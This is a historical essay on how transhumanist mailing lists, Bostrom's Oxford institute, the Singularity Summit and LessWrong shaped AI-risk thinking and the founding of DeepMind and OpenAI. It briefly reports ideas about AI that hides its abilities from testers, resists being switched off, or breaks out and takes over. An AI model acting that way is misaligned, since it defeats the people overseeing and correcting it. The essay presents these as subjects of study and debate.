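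Hibbard had also proposed in 2001 that designers build machines to value the signs of human happiness. Yudkowsky objected in a draft book chapter that a superintelligence might satisfy such a goal by filling space with tiny smiling faces. In June 2006 Hibbard protested at being singled out. Yudkowsky replied on SL4 and three related lists that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes but Hibbard had published his. The chapter appeared in 2008 in an Oxford University Press book that Bostrom co-edited, so some arguments from the lists did reach an academic audience.

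In October 2009 a newcomer called Luke posted a to-do list for safe AI that began with defining "friendly" and writing automated tests for it. Matt Mahoney, a regular, replied that even the first step was hopeless. He argued that a full definition would have to describe what 10 billion people want, which would take 10¹⁷ bits if each person knows about 10 million bits of information that nobody else knows. He thought the tests would fail too, because a tester cannot tell whether a machine is lying or judge answers from something more intelligent than itself.

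Luke pointed out that some answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as the key to a coded message. Mahoney asked what a tester should conclude if the machine reports that it cannot find the key because no faster method exists. That might be true, or the machine might be hiding what it can do. Safety researchers still struggle with the second possibility. Luke had already lost patience with the list, telling the regulars it was "no wonder you guys can't get anything done".

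### Who came from SL4

List members Michael Vassar, Peter de Blanc and Nick Hay went on to work on AI. Vassar became president of the Singularity Institute, and de Blanc and Hay worked with Yudkowsky on the theory of self-modifying programs. Hay later took a doctorate at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, an AI professor who became a leading voice on safety. Wei Dai also posted to the list from 2002 to 2008, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*.

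Legg is a weaker case. His contact was with the wider circle around SL4, and he argued with Yudkowsky on a neighbouring list about AI and in blog comments. According to *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009), he spoke on "Machine Super Intelligence" to 50 people at a transhumanist meeting in London in October 2009. But Legg was a professional AI researcher, and these groups more plausibly influenced his views on the danger than his decision to work on AI.

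Wei Dai ran another list, about the idea that all possible universes exist. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, Dai told its members in 2010 that interest in such ideas seemed to correlate very strongly with interest in the Singularity. Dai had been interested in the Singularity before starting the list. This suggests that some of the overlap between groups came from temperament, since people who enjoy very abstract arguments could find one list after another without being converted by any of them.

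By then SL4 was fading, and members increasingly used it to pass on notices from elsewhere. One member forwarded the institute's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* from LessWrong (Salamon, 2009). In March 2011 another member proposed formally closing the list, noting that LessWrong had about a thousand times as much traffic. Few people responded, and he unsubscribed after seeing nothing but spam. The archive is awkward to read because each message has its own page. In August 2021 Ngo offered to pay someone to put it all into a single file (*SL4 in more legible format*, Ngo, 2021).

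## Nick Bostrom, organised transhumanism and Oxford

Nick Bostrom, born in Sweden in 1973, joined the Extropians list in 1995. He had already studied AI, along with philosophy, mathematics and logic, for a degree he finished at the University of Gothenburg the year before. The list gave him people to argue with about cryonics, uploading and superintelligence. In his first philosophical paper, in 1997, he proposed that some philosophers specialise in prediction. He wanted them to ask whether anyone could program a superintelligence to be good, and whether it could outwit people who had taken precautions against it.

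Bostrom was also working towards a doctorate, which he received from the London School of Economics in 2000. Unlike Yudkowsky, he had a professional reason to turn these arguments into papers that other philosophers would read.

### The World Transhumanist Association

In February 1998, Bostrom told the Extropians list about the World Transhumanist Association, which he had founded with the British philosopher David Pearce (Bostrom 1998, *Announcement*). Its mission was to turn transhumanism into "a mainstream academic discipline". Membership was free, and the association would publish a journal, hold conferences and inform the public about the risks of new technologies as well as the benefits.

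The founders wanted room for every political view, whereas the Extropians were largely libertarian. According to *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, they also hoped to avoid the "cultishness" that some critics saw in earlier transhumanist groups. But they did not break with the Extropians. Bostrom wrote the association's FAQ, a long statement of transhumanist beliefs, with major contributions from Pearce, Max More, Anders Sandberg and Kathryn Aegis, an American feminist and disability rights activist. More than fifty people commented on the drafts.

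The association held an annual conference called TransVision but had little formal structure until 2001, when Bostrom met the sociologist James Hughes and the philosopher Mark Walker to reorganise it. Hughes became secretary, and the association soon had a constitution and a network of local groups. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. The Extropy Institute had an eighth as many members in 1995, but they had paid to join.

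Transhumanism as a whole never became a mainstream discipline, but the association's journal published the paper that made one of its members' worries, existential risk, a subject for scholars.

### The paper on existential risks

Bostrom first presented the paper in April 2001 at the Foresight Institute's Senior Associates gathering, where Yudkowsky and his supporters had discussed starting the Singularity Institute a year earlier. In May, Bostrom (2001) sent the Extropians list a link to the text, with a "spoiler-warning" for anyone going to TransVision in Berlin, where he planned to present it again. The final version came out in 2002 in the association's Journal of Evolution and Technology, after comments from several anonymous referees.

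In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) classified risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car and a fatal crash are both personal risks, but the victim can endure only the first. A recession and a genocide differ in the same way, but affect a whole country or people. An existential risk affects everyone, and would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential.

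The definition covers much more than extinction because it also refers to what life could become. Bostrom expected people to develop into "posthumans", with far greater abilities and longer lives, and he counted a permanent failure to get there as an existential disaster even if nobody died. He named his four classes partly after T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

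| Class | What happens | An example without AI | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly | Nuclear war | A badly programmed superintelligence kills everyone |
| Crunch | People survive but never become posthuman | A world government that stops progress | Only in a footnote, about an AI that holds humanity back |
| Shriek | People become posthuman, but in a very narrow and undesirable way | A repressive global regime | A flawed superintelligence, an uploaded mind or the owners of the first superintelligence take over |
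| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything people value | Conquest by aliens in the distant future | Uploads and machine minds that copy themselves crowd out anyone who spends time on things like play |

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability, mainly to start a discussion. He put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. Drexler's technology therefore still worried him more than AI did. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25%, though he called this a subjective opinion.

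In 1998 Bostrom had thought it fairly unlikely that anyone would build his park-bench machine by accident, but now he described how that might happen. People ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The programmers have mistakenly promoted a subgoal to a "supergoal". These were Yudkowsky's terms, and Bostrom referred readers to Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI for further analysis. This is one of the clearest cases of an argument passing from the people around the mailing lists into an academic paper.

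Like Yudkowsky in 1999, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology. He thought people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later, and that having nanotechnology first would do little to reduce them. Bostrom called the more general policy of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones "differential technological development". He also thought that, as a last resort, countries might have to pre-emptively attack a country that refused to regulate nanotechnology that could destroy the biosphere. Yudkowsky now makes a similar argument about attacking data centres.

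The acknowledgements and references show whom Bostrom had been talking to. He thanked Hanson, Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute and the Foresight audience, and he cited the 1998 discussion, the transhumanist FAQ and an article by Hanson from *Extropy*. He also thanked the philosopher John Leslie, whose 1996 book *The End of the World* had already discussed several of the same risks, so a philosopher could have written about human extinction without the mailing lists. But Bostrom probably would not have found as much detailed argument about superintelligence anywhere else in 2001.

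Bostrom warned readers not to trust their sense of which futures are plausible, because much of it comes from films and novels. Writers prefer disasters in which heroes can fight back, so people may overestimate the chance of a war against robots and underestimate the chance of sudden extinction. He thought a conventional war between people and robots of roughly human ability was extremely unlikely. His warning counts against the idea that he simply took his fears from science fiction, although he could have known about the bias and still been influenced by it.

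### How many lives a second

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates what humanity loses by settling space later than it could. This time Bostrom published in *Utilitas*, a philosophy journal with no connection to transhumanism. His calculation covers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. One version assumes that future people will be minds running on computers, and the more cautious version assumes that they will have ordinary human bodies.

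| | Simulated people | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| What each star could support | 10⁴² computer operations a second | 10¹⁰ people |
| What one person needs | 10¹⁷ operations a second | Already counted |
| People alive at once | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | About 10²⁹ | Over 10¹³ |

For simulated people, multiplying the first two numbers gives 10⁵⁵ operations a second, and dividing by 10¹⁷ gives 10³⁸ people. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives. A century has roughly three billion seconds, so about 3 × 10²⁸ lives are lost each second, which Bostrom gives as about 10²⁹. The same division for biological people gives about thirty trillion lives a second.

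The inputs are speculative. Bostrom took his estimate of a star's computing power from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury, another participant in the online discussions, and the estimate assumes Drexler's advanced nanotechnology. Bostrom said the exact numbers did not matter, only that they were huge.

Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible should aim simply to minimise existential risk, even though these sums seem to make faster technological progress the most valuable thing to work on. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could hardly change the date of settlement by more than decades. If the resources last a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes 1% of them. Cutting the risk of never settling space by one percentage point saves as much. Even a slight gain in safety is therefore worth far more than any speed-up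 people could realistically achieve.

Only the multiplication by 10¹³ stars depends on space colonisation. If nobody can ever live beyond the solar system, nearly all the lost lives drop out of the total. The argument for preferring safety to speed would still hold, because it depends on how long the future lasts rather than how many stars it includes. If ten billion people could live on Earth for another million years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10,000 years, much longer than any delay people are likely to cause. But the total at stake would be about 10¹⁴ lives, far fewer than in Bostrom's calculation. O'Neill had also argued for space settlement by calculating how many more people could live there, though on the scale of asteroids and centuries.

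A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A counterargument to the argument of astronomical waste*, questions whether those future lives would be good. It argues that people thrive only in particular conditions and have always been better at inventing tools than at using them wisely, so new technology is likely to change those conditions in ways nobody intended. The post claims only that nobody can tell whether future lives will be good, not that they will be miserable.

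Bostrom had replied in the original paper that most people think even present lives are usually worth living, and that a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. This shows that such a civilisation could give its people good lives, but the objection is about whether it would be wise enough to do so. His definition of existential risk gives a better answer. It counts a future full of wretched lives as an existential disaster, so preventing one is part of reducing existential risk. The drawback is that this then involves much more than keeping humanity alive.

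Bostrom also considered the view that only people who exist now or will exist anyway matter, so nothing is lost if possible people are never born. On this view, extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of six billion lives, which is terrible but comparable to world poverty. If there is even a 1% chance that people alive today will live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space, they too have an enormous amount to gain. But they have to survive until then, so speed matters as well as safety. In 2026, More took much the same position against Yudkowsky.

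The forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes that people now mostly use the phrase for the loss if humanity never expands, while Bostrom's title referred to the loss from expanding late.

### An institute at Oxford

By 2003 Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford. Another philosopher there, Julian Savulescu, told him that James Martin, a computing entrepreneur turned futurist, was planning to pay for research on the future. Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, repeats a story that he won Martin over at a dinner, but Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner happened when. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, the largest gift it had received. A small part of this paid for the Future of Humanity Institute, with a few staff for three years. The mailing lists had helped form Bostrom's interests, but he met Martin through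 his university post.

The lists supplied Bostrom with colleagues. Sandberg, who had helped with the FAQ as a student, interviewed in July 2005 and started work the following January. He and Bostrom lodged in the house of the influential moral philosopher Derek Parfit. Hanson became a research associate, and Drexler joined in 2011. Yudkowsky never joined the staff, but he spoke at the institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophes and wrote a paper with Bostrom on the ethics of AI.

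In its early years the institute had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom, so at least two of the first four were former Extropians. Others came by different routes, such as Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher who was more concerned with poverty and helped to found effective altruism. The staff eventually grew to about 40, of whom known Extropians were a small minority.

At first the institute worked mainly on human enhancement, with money from the European Union. In 2007 it held a workshop on uploading, under the more sober name of whole brain emulation, and Sandberg and Bostrom published a technical roadmap the next year. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that the staff had to write papers other academics would recognise, sometimes on less relevant subjects, to keep the institute funded. Between November 2005 and July 2007 they produced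 40 journal papers. They also kept some of their old interests. The institute's publication list includes a paper co-written with Yudkowsky on AI systems that accept correction, and another on how fast rival civilisations might settle the universe.

### What *Superintelligence* changed

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk in general. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. He circulated an early manuscript at the institute's first AI conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the new company DeepMind also spoke.

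The argument for danger rests on two claims from a 2012 paper by Bostrom. The first, which he had already argued for in 1998, is that intelligence and goals are independent. The second is that machines with very different goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. By then he had replaced his park bench example with his best-known one, in which a machine that runs a paperclip factory turns first the Earth and then much of space into more factories.

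Most of this was familiar to readers of the mailing lists, but the book reached a far larger audience and became a New York Times bestseller. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and Sam Altman, who later ran OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee.

The book also helped bring in money. The institute's original funding from Martin's school was £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker inspired by effective altruism, gave it £13.3 million, about ten times as much. Sandberg connects the increase with the book's success, though effective altruists were also becoming richer and more interested in AI at the time. The institute had hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and it now added a large team working on AI governance. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano,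 who both spent time there, later helped develop the method of training language models on people's judgements of the models' answers.

The institute's work has critics. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, told Ough that the forecast of a single machine breaking out and taking over now looks outdated, because many different AI systems are developing side by side. Drexler made a similar criticism while working at the institute. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar there, thinks that much of its work was poor and that sorting risks into separate categories obscures the institutions that cause them. Ough also suggests that Bostrom may have made AI company leaders more aware of how much power the technology might give them.

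### Why the institute closed

In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from hiring or raising money. Researchers left, and much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

The staff mostly blame bureaucracy. One administrator counted 308 emails needed to release a small grant that the funder and the university had already approved. During the pandemic, a team that had successfully forecast COVID-19 could not expand its work because the university would have found the offered grant too difficult to handle.

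Former staff also criticised the institute's management. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had held a senior post there, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while the institute mostly wanted ideas that might change the world. The institute had also become larger than the faculty that housed it.

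In 2023 the university suspended Bostrom for several months while it investigated a racist email he had sent to the Extropians list in 1996. Bostrom says Oxford told him that the matter had nothing to do with the closure and that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. The email can't have started the institute's trouble with the university, since the hiring freeze began more than two years before the email became public. Oxford has said little beyond thanking the institute for its contribution, and the faculty's chair declined to comment, so the detailed accounts come almost entirely from the institute's side.

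The governance team had already left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions, and it continues as the Centre for the Governance of AI. Dozens of other former staff now work on AI in companies, think tanks and government.

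## The Singularity Summit, wealthy donors and the AI companies

In February 2006 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, gave the Singularity Institute $100,000. The institute now had one of the rich Silicon Valley Singularitarians that Yudkowsky's 1999 plan had called for. Thiel got involved partly because Yudkowsky's work had impressed him, according to a note from the institute's director, Tyler Emerson, in Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*. Three months later, Thiel and the institute helped launch the Singularity Summit, a conference that introduced the institute to many more wealthy and well-connected people.

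### From Stanford to New York

The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006, and admission was free. In *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Yudkowsky (2006) told the Extropy Institute's mailing list that seats were filling quickly. Thiel's hedge fund and a student chapter of Bostrom's World Transhumanist Association co-sponsored the event. The main speaker was Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* had come out the year before.

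Drexler, Christine Peterson, Bostrom, Max More and Yudkowsky spoke, so the audience heard people from most of the earlier groups in a single day. The speakers also included outsiders such as Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, and the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who appeared from Maine as a life-size 3D image.

The Summit soon became a bigger business. Forbes (2009) reported more than 800 people at that year's event in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498. If everyone had paid full price, ticket sales would have totaled about $400,000, four times Thiel's first gift. The institute would have kept much less, since some people presumably got in free and the event cost money to run.

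The institute wanted to teach this audience the basics of AI risk, but most of the programme was about other things. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists the talks from every year. None of the 2008 titles mentions danger from AI. In 2010 the subjects included animal intelligence and a mouse that regrows tissue. Four science fiction writers spoke over the years: Cory Doctorow, Gregory Benford, David Brin and Vinge.

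A few talks did matter to AI safety. In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described the intermediate goals that most self-improving machines would share, an idea Bostrom later built on. Chris Olah, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, spoke in 2012. He was then a young programmer with funding from Thiel to work on his own projects instead of going to university.

Luke Muehlhauser, who took over the institute in 2011, credited the Summit with much of the institute's access to cultural, academic and business elites. The list of speakers supports his claim, though he was describing his own organisation's success. Around the end of 2012 the institute sold the conference and its own name to Singularity University, a teaching organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded. The institute then renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

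### What Thiel was paying for

Thiel did not share the institute's main worry. At the 2009 Summit he said his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline.

AI was only one of Thiel's causes. Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*, an interview conducted between Summit sessions, mentions that in 2006 he promised up to $3.5 million in matching funds for research on ageing, 35 times his first gift to the Singularity Institute. In 2010 he invited wealthy people to an evening for eight unusual charities, including the Singularity Institute, the Foresight Institute and Humanity Plus (the new name of Bostrom's association). Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* estimates that about 200 people came. Thiel offered to match each guest's donations,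 up to $1,000 for each charity.

Like many of the Extropians, Thiel apparently saw longer lives, nanotechnology and AI as parts of one hopeful project. He could therefore consistently fund both people who worried about superintelligence and people who wanted to build it.

### How DeepMind found its first investor

Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game designer from London, met Shane Legg while studying neuroscience at University College London. In 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

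Legg already knew the people around the institute. He had worked for Ben Goertzel's company Webmind and had argued with Yudkowsky online. Konstantinou reports in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* that Legg first took superintelligence seriously after hearing Yudkowsky give a talk.

According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the Summit. In August 2010 he gave a talk in San Francisco on using the brain's general methods as a guide to building AGI. His opening slide showed DeepMind's logo, and the talk was the company's first public appearance. Hodson calls the lecture an alibi, because Hassabis's real aim was to get one minute with Thiel.

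Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel at a party in Thiel's house. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, also credit Yudkowsky with the introduction. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, so he started by talking about the bishop and the knight, which have the same nominal value but very different strengths. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he later said, in a remark Business Insider quotes from The New York Times. Thiel asked the founders back the next day to pitch their company.

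Thiel invested about $2.25 million. Hodson gives the figure as £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised, about the same amount at the exchange rate of the time. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that the money bought half the company. Later investors presumably reduced that share, but Pulse Nigeria's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* reports from company records that Thiel's fund still held more than 25%, more than Hassabis, when Google bought DeepMind in January 2014.

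DeepMind might not have found this money anywhere else. Mallaby says Hassabis had "no plan B", because nobody else was crazy enough to back an AI company whose first product was clearly more than a decade away. If so, the Summit made a difference to the company's start, but it did not give the founders their ambition, because Hassabis had wanted to build AI since his teens.

The difference may not have lasted long, though. By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind because it had become too expensive and too mainstream, according to a LessWrong review of Mallaby's book. Within about a year Google, Facebook and Elon Musk all wanted to buy it. Without the Summit, someone would probably have funded a company like DeepMind two or three years later, though perhaps not DeepMind itself.

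### From reading Yudkowsky to funding the field

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, came across Yudkowsky's essays in 2009. He arranged to meet Yudkowsky and began giving money to the institute. He spoke at the Summit in 2011 and 2012, then helped found two organisations that study extreme risks, the Future of Life Institute in the United States and Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Max Tegmark, a physicist and another founder of the Future of Life Institute, had also spoken at the 2011 Summit.

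Tallinn is a clearer case of recruitment than Hassabis or Legg, because he began working on AI risk after reading Yudkowsky's essays and says they prompted him to do so. But he read them before he had any part in the Singularity Summit.

Tallinn has also invested in companies that build AI. The online post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* made him sound like one of DeepMind's original backers. He corrected it, explaining that his fund had joined only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. In 2021 he led the first large investment in Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded out of concern for safety.

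### Musk, Mars and OpenAI

Elon Musk was involved in space before AI. He founded SpaceX in 2002 with the aim of settling Mars, and in court in April 2026 he called the company "life insurance for life as we know it", according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). William Sauber had used much the same image in the L5 Society's newsletter in 1977. Musk didn't necessarily get it from there, because anyone who worries about disasters on Earth could think of a second planet as insurance.

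Musk met Hassabis because Thiel had invested in both their companies. In Mallaby's account, Musk told Hassabis that his own project was the most important in the world, since people could go to Mars if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis answered that if his AI wanted to follow them, it would build its own rocket. After a long silence, Musk said he thought he wanted to do AI too.

The reply exposed a gap in the argument for Mars. A colony protects people against disasters that stay on one planet, such as an asteroid or a plague, but offers little protection against an intelligent enemy that can travel.

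Musk (2024) gives a plainer account of the meeting in *Complaint*, a lawsuit he filed against OpenAI in San Francisco. He says that he met Hassabis at SpaceX's factory in 2012, where they discussed the greatest threats to society and Hassabis stressed the dangers of AI. He says he became increasingly concerned afterwards. He doesn't mention the rocket, so that story depends on Mallaby's account. In both accounts, Musk's concern grew out of a conversation with the head of an AI company.

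At the end of 2013 Musk learned that Google planned to buy DeepMind. He and Luke Nosek, another co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise the money to buy it first. Musk distrusted Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, who called him a "specist" for preferring humans to intelligent machines. Musk dated that argument to 2013 in his legal complaint, but to 2015 in his 2026 testimony. Hassabis turned Musk down because, according to Mallaby, Musk did not have enough computing power.

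In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. Later that year he helped found OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit laboratory. He says in his complaint against OpenAI that he gave it more than $44 million, though most reports of the trial put the figure at $38 million. Either amount is about four times what he had given for safety research, and it went to a laboratory that was building AI.

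His emails from the time show why he thought of OpenAI as a safety project. He first wanted to call it "Freemind", to contrast it with what he saw as DeepMind's plan for a single ruling AI. In another message, he wrote that if he believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to humanity's existence, "then action should follow belief", according to trial exhibits published by The Verge.

Musk later accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its mission for profit. In May 2026 a federal jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, PBS reported. The verdict did not settle whose account of the founding was right. Much of the complaint is Musk's version of events, but the emails it quotes are better evidence.

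### Why people who feared AI built it

Sam Altman, the other main founder of OpenAI, wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Musk to say he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop people from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it seemed better for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AI, run through a nonprofit, with safety as a basic requirement.

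Drexler had made much the same case for nanotechnology in 1986, and Yudkowsky had made it for AI in 1999. Altman could have learned the argument elsewhere, since the original Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would build the bomb first.

But every developer can say this about the others. Musk feared Google, so he helped to start OpenAI, which hired Ilya Sutskever away from Google to be its chief scientist. In early 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and told his colleagues to offer recruits more money. When OpenAI's ChatGPT became a sensation, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is war." Each founder had acted to reduce a danger but gave the others a reason to hurry, so the belief that nobody could stop AI was partly self-fulfilling.

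Musk and Altman could reply that Google was already far ahead in 2015 and would have kept going without a rival. On that view, OpenAI mostly changed who built the technology and how openly, and competition from people who took the danger seriously was better than none. This defence is reasonable if the newcomers stay more careful than Google. Musk argues in his lawsuit that OpenAI did not, but he is not a neutral judge because he now runs a competing AI company.

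In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was still far outside mainstream opinion, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

Taken literally, the remark is hard to believe. The researchers who made large neural networks work did far more to bring AGI closer, and most of them owed nothing to Yudkowsky. Altman's claim about DeepMind is better supported, because several accounts confirm the introduction to Thiel.

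In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that nothing else Musk had done could make up for the harm that launching OpenAI had done to humanity's chances of survival. He thought the launch had destroyed an early spirit of cooperation and turned AI into a contest over who would own it. Yudkowsky's own institute had helped its main donor find an AI company to invest in, and he now thinks such companies should stop.

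### The Culture novels

The heads of the AI companies still use the Summit's vocabulary. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Altman saying "We are now, like, in the singularity", while Hassabis has said humanity is in its "foothills".

Several leaders of AI companies turn to the Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks when they describe the future they hope for. The Culture is a rich society spread across the galaxy, in which nobody has to work and vastly superhuman machines called Minds run almost everything. Boucher and McAvan (2026) collect the evidence in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*. Hassabis has called the series "the best picture of a post-AGI future". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, drew on one of the novels to argue that the Culture's values are a winning strategy, in an essay on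 the benefits of AI. Musk named his family office after another of the novels.

Boucher and McAvan find this odd, because Banks was a socialist who detested the very rich. They argue that Banks gives the executives a ready-made and attractive picture of life with superintelligence, in which machines govern well and democratic politics has largely disappeared. They don't claim that the executives are simply trying to make the novels come true. They think the most revealing part is Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service, which does bad things for good ends. They think it appeals to people who expect AI to cause great upheaval before it brings abundance.

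The executives clearly like these books, but it is much harder to show that a novel changed what any of them did. Boucher and McAvan interpret the novels' appeal and give no evidence that the books influenced a particular decision. Banks's Minds are also mostly kind, so his novels are an unlikely source of the fear that led Musk to help start OpenAI.

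## LessWrong and Harry Potter fan fiction

Yudkowsky came to think that many people he argued with on SL4 did not reason well enough to discuss AI usefully. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he then went largely quiet on the list and worked on AI safety himself. He made less progress than he wanted, so he decided to teach the reasoning skills he thought the work required. He hoped this would eventually produce a community that could find and train researchers while he went back to research.

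Yudkowsky did the teaching on a public blog, Overcoming Bias, which opened in November 2006 with him and Robin Hanson as its main writers. The *Timeline of the rationality community* lists Bostrom on one of the blog's earliest lists of contributors, so the blog reunited three people from the 1998 discussion of Vinge. A blog suited newcomers better than an email list because someone who arrived through a search engine could read one essay and follow its links to the earlier essays it relied on, without subscribing.

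Yudkowsky wrote almost daily about cognitive biases, language, quantum mechanics, ethics and AI. Readers call these essays the Sequences. In February 2009 he used them to start LessWrong, a group blog where readers could write their own posts and vote on other people's. Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

### Why he taught reasoning first

Yudkowsky thought people could not learn from failures with superintelligence, as engineers usually do, because the first serious failure might kill everyone. They would have to work out in advance what would go wrong, with no experiments to correct them, and ordinary thinking errors do the most damage in that situation. He therefore wanted people to get better at noticing such errors before he tried to persuade them about AI. LessWrong banned discussion of the Singularity and artificial general intelligence for its first two months.

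Oliver Habryka, who now runs LessWrong, wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* report on grants made from effective altruists' donations that the early arguments for AI risk were hard to test with experiments or data. He wrote that judging them required a group of people used to assessing an argument by its logic and by how well it fitted other knowledge.

A critic could use the same fact against the community, because people who practise accepting arguments they can't test will probably accept some false ones. And if the teachers expect good reasoners to agree with them about AI, they may treat disagreement as a sign of bad reasoning. Hanson's disagreement is some evidence that the training didn't force anyone to agree. He knew the material as well as anybody, and in 2008 he argued at length on Overcoming Bias that Yudkowsky was wrong to expect a sudden takeoff.

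### How commenters became researchers

In 2009 Yudkowsky started blogging about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. His standard example was Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor shows you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. You may take both, or only the closed one. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that one, and nothing if it predicted you would take both.

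Many philosophers say you should take both, because your choice can't change what is already in the boxes. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000.

This matters more for software than for people. Anyone with a copy of a program can run it and see what it will do, so a program may often face good predictors, or exact copies of itself. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Yudkowsky proposed that an agent should choose as if it were fixing the result of a calculation, wherever that calculation takes place. The predictor has in effect run the same calculation, so such an agent takes only the closed box.

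LessWrong readers responded with their own theories. Wei Dai, who had already posted to the Extropians list and SL4, proposed a rival called updateless decision theory. The discussion led to a workshop and then to a research mailing list. Some later posts, such as "A model of UDT with a halting oracle", were formal mathematics. Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's director, compared the discussion to Polymath, a project in which mathematicians solve problems together in blog comments.

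People who began as commenters did research together, but the blogs were slow to supply staff. One reader complained that after several years the blogs hadn't brought the institute a single full-time researcher on Friendly AI, while granting that a few people were almost certainly doing better work because of the Sequences. Dai had been interested in such questions long before LessWrong existed, so he found collaborators there rather than a new subject.

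### The story

In February 2010, under the pen name Less Wrong, Yudkowsky began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* on FanFiction.net, a site where fans post stories about other authors' characters. The story came out in instalments until March 2015 and ran to about 660,000 words, longer than *War and Peace*.

In J. K. Rowling's novels, the orphaned Harry grows up with an aunt and uncle who despise him. In Yudkowsky's version, the aunt has married an Oxford professor, and Harry arrives at the wizards' school having studied science and read a lot of science fiction. He tries to discover by experiment how magic works. He also persuades Draco Malfoy, whose family looks down on wizards with non-magical parents, to test the family's beliefs about heredity, which the evidence contradicts. His most impressive teacher turns out to be the villain, Voldemort. After his friend Hermione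 is killed, Harry sets out to defeat death, a goal the Extropians shared.

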